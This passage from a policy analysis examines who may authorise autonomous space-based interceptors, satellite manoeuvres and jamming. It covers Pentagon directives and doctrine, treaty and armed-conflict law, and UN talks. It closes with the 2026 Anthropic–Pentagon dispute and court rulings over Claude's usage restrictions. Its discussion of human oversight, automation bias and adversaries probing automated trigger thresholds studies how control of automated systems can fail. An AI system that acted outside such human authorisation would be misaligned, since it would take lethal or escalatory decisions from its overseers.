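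This exemption reflects how much physical damage a weapon does, which may be a poor guide to how dangerous it is to use. Jamming a missile-warning satellite does no physical damage, but the satellite's owner could mistake the loss of signal for the start of a nuclear attack. The directive also excludes cyber systems entirely. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, who co-authored the aircraft-identification experiments described earlier, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already covered them.

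A satellite that shot back would face stricter rules. It might qualify for the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, if the Pentagon counts a satellite as a vehicle, but an operator would have to be able to stop the shot. A satellite in low orbit with a single ground station usually couldn't meet that condition because it would be out of contact.

A space-based interceptor selects or engages targets by design, so the directive clearly covers it. If it can fire automatically, the Pentagon might try to use the exemption for local defence, which doesn't require the weapon to be at the base it protects. But that wording fits a battery guarding an airfield much better than a network guarding a continent, especially as defenders usually don't know where a missile is heading during its boost phase. Senior review therefore seems necessary, even if commanders would keep the automatic mode switched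 off in peacetime, as Guetlein suggests, because the requirement depends on whether a weapon has such a mode.

However, companies could build prototypes, and perhaps fly the demonstrations planned for 2027, before the first review. Formal development can begin after much of the early design work, and tests and experiments don't count as fielding under the directive.

Supervision, as the directive defines it, could also give people more time. A supervised weapon must let an operator end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but the operator doesn't have to approve the launch. In the earlier example, an officer had ten seconds to approve a shot. If the interceptor launched automatically as soon as the system had a track, the officer would have the length of its flight, up to 125 seconds, to call it off, minus the time the command takes to arrive.

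This works only if the link holds and the interceptor can reliably steer away or destroy itself. False alarms would also make it expensive. If one in 1,000 of the roughly 6,500 potential missile events a month falsely triggered a launch, the defence would use up six or seven interceptors a month, worth about $140 million at the Congressional Budget Office's price per satellite. Each launch would also leave a gap in coverage, and other countries might see the launch without knowing that someone was about to cancel it.

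### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the guide to how American forces choose what to attack. The document is unclassified but unpublished. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed it, a new chapter contrasts current practice, in which a person initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

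This chapter describes a possible future and doesn't approve any weapon, so an autonomous interceptor would still have to comply with Directive 3000.09. The doctrine warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps them responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide any.

The change may matter more for decisions that are closely related to targeting. "Actions" could include redirecting a satellite's sensor, matching its detections with other data or nominating a target, and AI could start these steps on its own without necessarily triggering a senior review.

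In June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue a new version and required it to review the policy every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls on the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The new rules could therefore be either tighter or looser.

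The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced an update by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued the new version quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide to the rules, though it may no longer be current. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. For space, a useful update would state when a sensor counts as part of a weapon system and whether defending a whole country can count as local defence.

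The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September. A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and a target of 1 October 2027 for an initial capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Creating a full combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

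The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems on a large scale, and it does not mention space. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service is to set up a component of the command, so the Space Force may still play a part. The command wouldn't change who may authorise an autonomous weapon, because Directive 3000.09 applies to every combatant command, but it could put more pressure on reviewers to approve weapons quickly.

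### Nuclear weapons and the warnings before them

Governments have made firmer promises about human control of nuclear weapons. How far those promises reach into warning systems depends on their wording.

| Commitment | What people must control | Does it reach missile warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use | Yes, for critical steps |
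| Joint American, British and French statement, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes, for critical steps |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not directly |
| US defence law, December 2024 | Positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions | Not directly |

The word "informing" matters most here, because a missile warning would be among the main information a president uses to decide. But neither 2022 document defines "critical", so the Pentagon could automate much of the work that comes before people release and assess a missile report and still claim to have kept its promise.

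Northrop Grumman's false-track filter marks doubtful tracks. If it deleted them instead, no person would control that decision, and a deletion would be critical if the missile were real. The commitment doesn't specify whether the Pentagon may automate a step that is almost always harmless.

One version of the American promise may also have lapsed. A framework issued with President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 in 2024 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human from the steps critical to informing or executing a nuclear decision. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the June 2026 memorandum rescinds Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance, which would include the framework. The 2024 law doesn't depend on the framework, but its wording concerns carrying out a decision more than the warning that leads to one.

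Russia has joined neither the 2022 statement nor the one by Biden and Xi. It is thought to keep a partly automatic system, Perimeter, that could pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the country's leadership. According to most accounts, officers would still have to act before any missile was launched.

None of these promises covers the decision to fire a space-based interceptor, because the interceptor carries no nuclear weapon. But its target might carry one, and shooting down a Russian test rocket by mistake could start the kind of crisis the promises are meant to prevent.

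### The Outer Space Treaty

The United States, Russia and China are all parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and bans all weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit, such as interceptors and jammers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited space-based missile defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

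Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to conduct their activities in space with "due regard" for other countries' interests. If a government has reason to believe that something it plans could harmfully interfere with others' peaceful activities in space, it must consult them first. Another government that expects such interference may also ask for consultations.

Governments can't consult each other in the seconds before a satellite automatically moves out of another craft's way. They could explain beforehand how their satellites will behave, such as how close another craft may come before they move and in which direction they usually go. This would be sensible for civilian constellations, but an opponent would learn exactly how to provoke a manoeuvre by a military satellite, so armed forces have a good reason to keep the rules secret. Article IX doesn't say how much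 a government must disclose, and governments have rarely, if ever, used its consultation procedure formally.

China's 2021 complaint about Starlink relied on Article V of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires governments to report dangers to astronauts. China also cited Article VI, which makes a country responsible for what its companies do in space. A government therefore remains responsible when an operator leaves a manoeuvre to software. Compensation is harder to win because, under the Liability Convention of 1972, a country pays for damage in orbit only if it, or people it is responsible for, were at fault. If nobody chose the manoeuvre, the claimant might have to show that people designed, tested or supervised the software badly.

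### The law of armed conflict in orbit

During a war, armed forces must distinguish military targets from civilian objects. The fullest statement of this rule is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage. Russia and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts many of its principles as customary law. Some lawyers question whether the protocol's detailed rules extend to space, because the rules refer to war on land, at sea and in the air, but the Outer Space Treaty applies international law generally to activities in space.

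Many satellites have both military and civilian users. Soldiers, airlines and ambulances use the same navigation signals, and a company may sell images to both armed forces and farmers. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat warned the United Nations that commercial satellites used in the war in Ukraine could become legitimate targets. Whether a satellite is a legitimate target depends on how people are using it at the time, which tracking data generally can't show.

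When there is doubt about an object normally used for civilian purposes, the protocol requires an attacker to presume that it is civilian. It doesn't define how much doubt triggers this presumption. Even the suspicious analyst in the earlier example put the chance that an approaching inspection satellite was hostile at only about 3 in 100. Software could put that satellite at the top of a list because everything else scored lower, but a high rank would not make it a lawful target.

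Attackers must also take precautions. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes clear that it is not. They must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. In orbit, that includes harm from debris. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces. Software can help assess this risk because it can calculate the likely paths of fragments much faster than a person can.

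Which checks are feasible depends on the time available. An officer with ten seconds to decide can't consult a lawyer, so the law doesn't require it. But a government that lacked time because it had bought too few interceptors would have a weaker argument than one surprised by an attack. The law gives no formula for how much a country must spend to allow for better checks.

Jamming is harder to classify. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence", whether in offence or defence. Destroying a missile or satellite clearly qualifies, but governments and lawyers disagree about whether temporary interference that breaks nothing does. Automatic jammers could therefore avoid the strictest rules on attack, as well as the Pentagon's senior review, though armed forces must still take constant care to spare civilians in any military operation.

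These rules apply once there is an armed conflict. Before that, the United Nations Charter limits the use of force, with an exception for self-defence against an armed attack. If a state's software fired at an approaching satellite because it looked threatening, the state would have to justify the shot as self-defence, even if no official had judged the approach to be an attack.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

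Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the parties gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The parties did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, though the group may recommend that it should be, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The United Nations secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes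 the law of armed conflict, called it a missed opportunity.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. American officials have generally preferred national policies and non-binding principles, while Russia has argued that existing law is enough.

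In 2023 the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic listed China, along with the United States and Russia, among countries that had consistently resisted treaty negotiations. Yet China has also said it supports banning some autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper it described the unacceptable kind as lethal, free of human control from start to finish, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what people expect. An interceptor that people could switch off wouldn't fit that description, so China could support a ban on those weapons and still build such an interceptor.

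The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. One of its proposed restrictions would limit targets to objects that are military by nature. A long-range missile carrying a warhead would meet that test, but a commercial satellite that sometimes helps an army would not. A treaty along these lines might therefore allow automatic missile defence but forbid automatic attacks on many satellites.

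The convention does not exclude space, and the experts' working definition covers any weapon that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention, which could include an automatic interceptor in orbit. But the mandate concerns "lethal" weapons. That word poorly describes an attack on an uncrewed satellite, and governments could disagree about whether it applies. A tracking satellite or threat-ranking program that does not engage targets would fall outside the definition, much as it falls outside the American directive.

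### The talks on space security

In separate negotiations on weapons in space, the main powers take different sides. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty, revised in 2014, that would ban placing any weapon in orbit. It would prohibit space-based interceptors whether or not a person approved each shot. The United States objects that nobody could verify compliance, and that the draft would let countries keep ground-based anti-satellite missiles, which both Russia and China have tested.

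The United States and its allies have preferred to restrict behaviour. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and 155 countries supported a United Nations resolution calling on others to do the same. Russia and China voted against it. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, proposed by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. China abstained.

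The General Assembly has since combined the two approaches in one working group, which is due to finish in 2028. Its mandate is to prevent an arms race in space "in all its aspects", which is broad enough for delegates to discuss autonomous satellites but doesn't mention them specifically. Rules about approaching another country's satellite would be the most natural place to start. Governments could agree to keep a minimum distance or give notice before an approach, and the rule would apply whether a person or a program was steering the satellite. Other governments could check compliance by tracking the satellite, but they couldn't see from the ground whether a person had approved its manoeuvre.

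## Arguments for and against delegating these decisions

A machine could decide whether to move a satellite, call an object hostile or fire an interceptor. People who favour delegation mostly argue from speed and the number of objects to track, while their critics mostly argue from the consequences of a mistake. An argument that holds for one of these decisions may fail for another, so both sides can be right if they have different decisions in mind.

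### Reasons to delegate

The most common argument for delegating these decisions is that some attacks succeed unless the defender responds within seconds, and people can't decide that quickly, so a machine has to. Major General Piper of NORAD and Kelly Hammett, who wanted satellites to defend themselves, hold versions of this view. So does Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who gave the example of having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

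People lack the time to decide against some missiles in their boost phase and against lasers, but not against most other threats. A missile from China would take about half an hour to reach the American mainland, so Michael's 90 seconds must apply to one stage of its flight or to a launch from much closer. The shortage of time for interceptors in orbit is also partly a choice, since a larger constellation would give officers longer to decide.

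Michael also said that a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what to shoot at. This is a problem of perception, so an operator with an hour to spare would have the same difficulty. Software therefore has to identify the target, but a person could still decide whether to trust the identification and fire.

Others argue that software should decide because it can watch every object, while people cannot, and any object that goes unwatched is unprotected. Whitworth's question about one person reviewing 1,000 objects suggests the same argument, and Gopalaswamy and Dant write that no human chain of command could act on thousands of tracks during a hypersonic attack. An analyst who spent one minute on each of the 50,000 or so catalogued objects would need about 100 eight-hour shifts to review them all once. However, this mainly supports letting software screen the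 objects. If it flagged 20 a day, the same analyst could spend 20 minutes on each within a single shift. A mass missile attack is different because every flagged object needs a response at once, although an officer might still have time to approve one plan for all of them.

The Space Review's June 2026 article argues that a satellite needs authority to act alone because an enemy can jam its link, leaving it unable to ask for instructions, and doing nothing may mean losing the satellite. A satellite out of contact does always follow some instruction, even if that instruction is to stay put. But it doesn't follow that the satellite should have more authority when it is jammed than when it is connected. The article describes jamming, dazzling and cyberattacks as daily or near-daily events. If so, a satellite that gained new powers whenever it lost contact would have them often, usually with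 no physical attack under way.

Pat Biltgen, an AI specialist at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, told Defense One that as AI becomes safer, a distracted person supervising it could make the whole system less safe. In his "worst nightmare", the lowest-ranked person on duty sits alone on Christmas Eve with a red button that turns off the United States. The reasoning is that if a machine makes fewer errors than a tired person, letting that person overrule it adds errors.

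Biltgen assumes that the machine is already safe, which is very hard to show for attacks that almost never happen. His nightmare is also a good argument against giving one exhausted person sole authority, and a second officer would fix that. Another drawback of software is that every copy of a program makes the same errors. If ten independent crews each misjudged an event 1% of the time, they would almost never all be wrong at once, but ten satellites running the same program on the same kind of data could all be wrong 1% of the time. Real crews share training and habits, so the true difference is smaller.

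The last argument for delegation is that the main objection to autonomous weapons, that a machine might wrongly kill someone, doesn't apply to missiles and uncrewed satellites because they carry no one. Michael called an automatic response in space low-risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". That assumes the software has identified the target correctly. A rocket climbing away from China could be carrying astronauts, and a 2003 study of boost-phase defence by physicists found that such a defence often couldn't distinguish an attack from a peaceful launch. The argument is strongest for a confirmed warhead coasting through space, but people usually have time to decide in that case.

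Michael has a strong case in his other example, a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe an attack in January 2024 on Tower 22, an American base in Jordan. The attacking drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired. It killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. An automatic laser might have shot down the friendly drone by mistake, but that would have been a much smaller loss. The same laser at an airfield with crewed aircraft would carry the risks that the Patriot batteries did in 2003.

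### Reasons to keep people in charge

Because a commander can choose only among the options on the screen, software that selects and ranks those options makes part of the decision, even when a person gives the final approval. Gopalaswamy and Dant illustrate this with FIREFLY, a laser for shooting down drones. Its specification covers what it can detect, track and defeat, but which target it engages first is "decided upstream", by whatever connects the sensor to the weapon. If ten drones arrive together and the laser needs five seconds for each, it reaches the last one after 45 seconds. At 50 metres per second, that drone flies more than 2 km in that time, so the ranking may determine which drone gets through.

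Software that filters information for commanders does what human staff have always done, but a commander can ask an analyst why something is missing from a list. Software can offer something similar if it keeps a record of the objects it dismissed and the reasons, and if someone regularly checks a sample of them. It also helps if an officer approves the ranking criteria beforehand instead of leaving them to a programmer.

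Another objection is that approval under pressure may be a formality. To approve a shot meaningfully, a person needs some time, some evidence apart from the machine's own output and a realistic chance to refuse. An officer under attack may have none of these, in which case the approval adds no judgement. Campaigners for "meaningful" human control want more than this formal approval. Biltgen has much the same worry about weak supervision, but he would rely less on the supervisor, whereas a critic would slow the process down or not build the weapon. Both sides can therefore cite the experiments on automation bias, so those experiments can't settle the argument.

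Still, even a poor human check can catch a gross error, such as a screen full of missiles that no sensor has detected. Armed forces could measure how well crews catch errors by giving them wrong recommendations during exercises and counting how many they reject. If a crew approved 19 out of 20 wrong recommendations, its approval would add little protection in a real attack.

In a well-known 2007 argument, the philosopher Robert Sparrow said that after a wrongful attack by an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. He reasoned that it is fair to blame people only for what they chose, or could have foreseen and prevented. The programmer can't foresee every situation, the commander didn't choose the particular target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. The Space Review raises a similar question about responsibility when a spacecraft decides by itself to approach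 another and sets off a diplomatic crisis.

Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. Whether that is fair depends on what the commander knew. An officer who switches on a system after seeing its false-alarm rate has accepted a known risk. That is no longer true if the supplier changed the software overnight. Responsibility can be unclear even when people stay in charge, as the spread of blame after the Minab school strike shows.

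A false label could also start a war. SBIRS satellites warn of short-range missiles as well as nuclear ones, so if one stopped working during a crisis, American leaders might not know whether the enemy wanted to hide a regional strike or a nuclear attack. James Acton, a nuclear-policy scholar, described this danger in 2018 and called it "entanglement". A rival's software could set off a nuclear crisis by misidentifying a warning satellite as a weapon and disabling it. American software could make the same mistake with a Russian or Chinese satellite.

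People could make that mistake too, and leaders would probably look at radar data before concluding that a nuclear attack had begun. But a person can also telephone the other government, which may be the most useful response when an object's purpose is unclear. Entanglement is a strong argument against letting machines damage or blind satellites, but it hardly applies to letting a warning satellite move itself out of danger, which could prevent the crisis by keeping the satellite working.

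Gopalaswamy and Dant ask about an adversary who learns what triggers the system. Their question applies to any program with a fixed rule, because such a program reacts the same way every time. Suppose a satellite dodges whenever another craft comes within a certain distance, between 0 and 100 km. An opponent could find that distance to within 1 km in seven approaches by halving the range of possibilities each time. Designers could make this harder by varying the distance at random, but that would also make the satellite harder to predict for their own testers and for operators of harmless spacecraft nearby. Human crews also have habits that an opponent can learn, though they may notice that someone is testing them.

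Finally, debris harms countries that had no part in the decision. A piece of aluminium 1 cm across, moving at 10 km per second, has about as much energy as a small car at 40 km per hour. Near geostationary orbit there is no air to bring fragments down, so they remain a hazard indefinitely. This is an argument against destroying satellites, whether a person or a machine decides, and many of the governments that backed the 2022 resolution on anti-satellite tests would presumably accept it. It is a poor argument against automation in general, because jamming and dodging create no debris, most fragments of a missile hit during its boost phase soon fall back to Earth, and automatic collision avoidance prevents debris.

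### A warning satellite that cannot call home

Several proposals would delegate some decisions and not others, and one example can test them all. An unidentified satellite approaches an American warning satellite in geostationary orbit, closing at 10 metres per second. When it is 50 km away, or 83 minutes from arrival, someone jams the warning satellite's link to the ground. The warning satellite could carry on as normal, move, jam the approaching satellite or, if it had a weapon, fire.

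Gopalaswamy and Dant want rules written and rehearsed in advance, like those for Israel's automatic sirens. For the warning satellite, a rule might be to move away at 1 metre per second if a craft comes within 20 km after the link has been silent for ten minutes. Officers and lawyers could spend months on the wording. In the example, the satellite would start moving 33 minutes before the other craft arrived and would shift by about 2 km in that time.

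The Space Force would find Israel's rehearsals harder to copy than its rules. Israel has had thousands of real launches to learn from, but there is no such record of attacks on satellites, so the Space Force would have to rehearse against imagined ones. Rules can also fail to cover unexpected situations. For example, a satellite might jam an approaching craft that turns out to be a friendly repair vehicle, because it hadn't yet received the vehicle's schedule.

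The question of who decides that a threat has accelerated is particularly awkward here, because nobody on the ground can change the satellite's settings once the jamming starts. If the satellite raised its own level of autonomy when it lost contact, an enemy could in effect make that decision by jamming it. It would be safer for an officer to set the level beforehand for a fixed period, such as 24 hours, and for the satellite to be unable to raise it. The drawback is that the enemy could keep jamming until the authorisation ran out.

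Someone also has to hold that authority. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but couldn't determine their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. People had plenty of time to decide, so faster software wouldn't have solved the problem. Gopalaswamy and Dant also want the government to buy Golden Dome's decision software as a separate component with open interfaces, warning that a single supplier would gain leverage over the government.

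The Space Review's article proposes an "authority architecture", a written scheme that sets out what a machine may decide in each situation, on what legal basis, and who answers for it. It has three parts:

- Space Force doctrine would set the thresholds at which a satellite may decide alone.
- Designers would build the limits into the hardware from the start, because adding them later would be expensive and likely to fail.
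- The satellite would record every decision it made while out of contact, in a form nobody could alter, and commanders would review the record once the link returned.

The recording is practical, since a one-megapixel image every second for 83 minutes comes to about 7.5 gigabytes, which a satellite could easily store. Investigators could then review the data the software used, correct a bad rule and find out who had approved it. However, the review would come after any damage, and the record would be lost with the satellite unless another satellite held a copy. Protection against tampering also shows only that nobody changed the data after it was recorded, so it wouldn't have caught the faulty speed measurements that misled NASA's DART spacecraft. The article's biggest gap is that it calls for clear thresholds but doesn't propose any, which leaves open what the warning satellite should do.

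Allowing autonomy only for reversible acts does give an answer, and a short calculation shows why it is attractive. Let *H* be the harm of acting when there is no attack, and *L* the loss if the attack is real and the satellite does nothing. If the act would prevent that loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is greater than:

*H* / (*H* + *L*)

Dodging and returning uses fuel that would keep the satellite operating for about two weeks. If the satellite has ten years left, that is 0.4% of the remaining life at stake. The harms in the table's other two rows are illustrative guesses.

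| Act | Harm if there is no attack (losing the satellite = 1) | Chance of attack that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge and return | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Jam the visitor briefly | 0.25 | 20% |
| Destroy the visitor | 10 | 91% |

In the earlier example, an approach raised the chance that a satellite was hostile from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, which is too low to justify even a dodge. If half of all attackers would jam the link, but only 1 in 100 harmless visits would coincide with jamming, then jamming multiplies the odds by 50 and raises the chance of an attack to about 7%. If 1 in 10 harmless visits coincide with jamming, the chance is only about 0.7%. With the 1 in 100 figure, an analyst who started from 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 1,000 would get about 60%.

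Dodging is justified in all three cases, but destroying the visiting spacecraft is not justified in any of them. Jamming it is justified only for the suspicious analyst, so whether jamming is justified depends on assumptions that people would have to program into the satellite beforehand.

Reversible actions can still do harm. An evasive maneuver could interrupt missile warning when it is most needed, and the approaching satellite's owner could mistake jamming for the start of an attack. A better rule would let the satellite do by itself only what is easy to undo and affects no other satellite, such as moving, closing a shutter or trying another link.

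The visitor could still follow the satellite when it moved. That would show someone was steering the visitor, but an inspection satellite might follow too. Under this rule, the United States would sometimes lose a satellite that a more aggressive machine could have saved. It has six geostationary SBIRS satellites and could probably accept that risk for one of them, but not for several at once.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

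The 2026 dispute that led the Pentagon to replace Anthropic's Claude centered on several of these arguments. Anthropic wanted to keep its two restrictions, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He wrote that they may prove critical for national defence, but that today's leading AI systems aren't reliable enough for them and the necessary safeguards don't yet exist. His objection, unlike Sparrow's, would therefore weaken as the technology improved. He cited no test results, and the Pentagon hasn't published any showing that the systems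 are reliable enough. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on reliability.

Missile defence was central to the negotiations, but the two sides disagree about what Amodei said. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December 2025 Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. Futurism, citing The Washington Post, reports that a defence official gave the answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out". In the official's account, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the missile was intercontinental and the meeting was in January. Anthropic called the claim "patently false"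 and said that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

Michael's account partly supports Anthropic. He said the company offered an exception for the missile scenario and another for drone swarms, but that he couldn't predict everything the Pentagon might need over the next 20 years. So both sides appear to have accepted automated missile defence by the end, but disagreed about whether to approve uses one at a time or permit all lawful uses at once. Neither account explains what a language model would do in those 90 seconds. Assigning interceptors to missiles, for example, is better suited to much faster and simpler algorithms.

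Michael's complaint about exceptions also applies to writing rules for the jammed satellite, because nobody can list every situation in advance. But "all lawful use" leaves the limits to law and policy, and the Pentagon writes much of the policy on autonomous weapons. Albergotti cites an article in the legal publication Lawfare, which argued that Congress should set these rules instead of leaving them to bargaining between a defence secretary and a company.

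The Pentagon also denied that autonomous weapons were the issue. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department didn't want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Michael's remarks about automatic missile defence, unless "human involvement" includes setting the rules beforehand.

The government's broader argument was about accountability. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, said a supplier can't expect to embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". The point is serious because voters can't remove a company's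 executives. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular operations and that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

Defense Secretary Hegseth went beyond changing suppliers and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company challenged both designations on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked one designation |
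| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the other |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Ruled for Anthropic and blocked the first designation permanently |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation, 2–1 |

The government argued that Anthropic's restrictions could create uncertainty and risk disabling military systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). In March, the California judge, Rita Lin, wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August she called the designation "illegal and baseless".

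The Washington court found that fear reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing things the Pentagon considered necessary and within its contract, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

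The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, although the wider designation remains blocked. Neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough to fire a weapon, or whether a machine should ever make that decision.

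Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided by early December.
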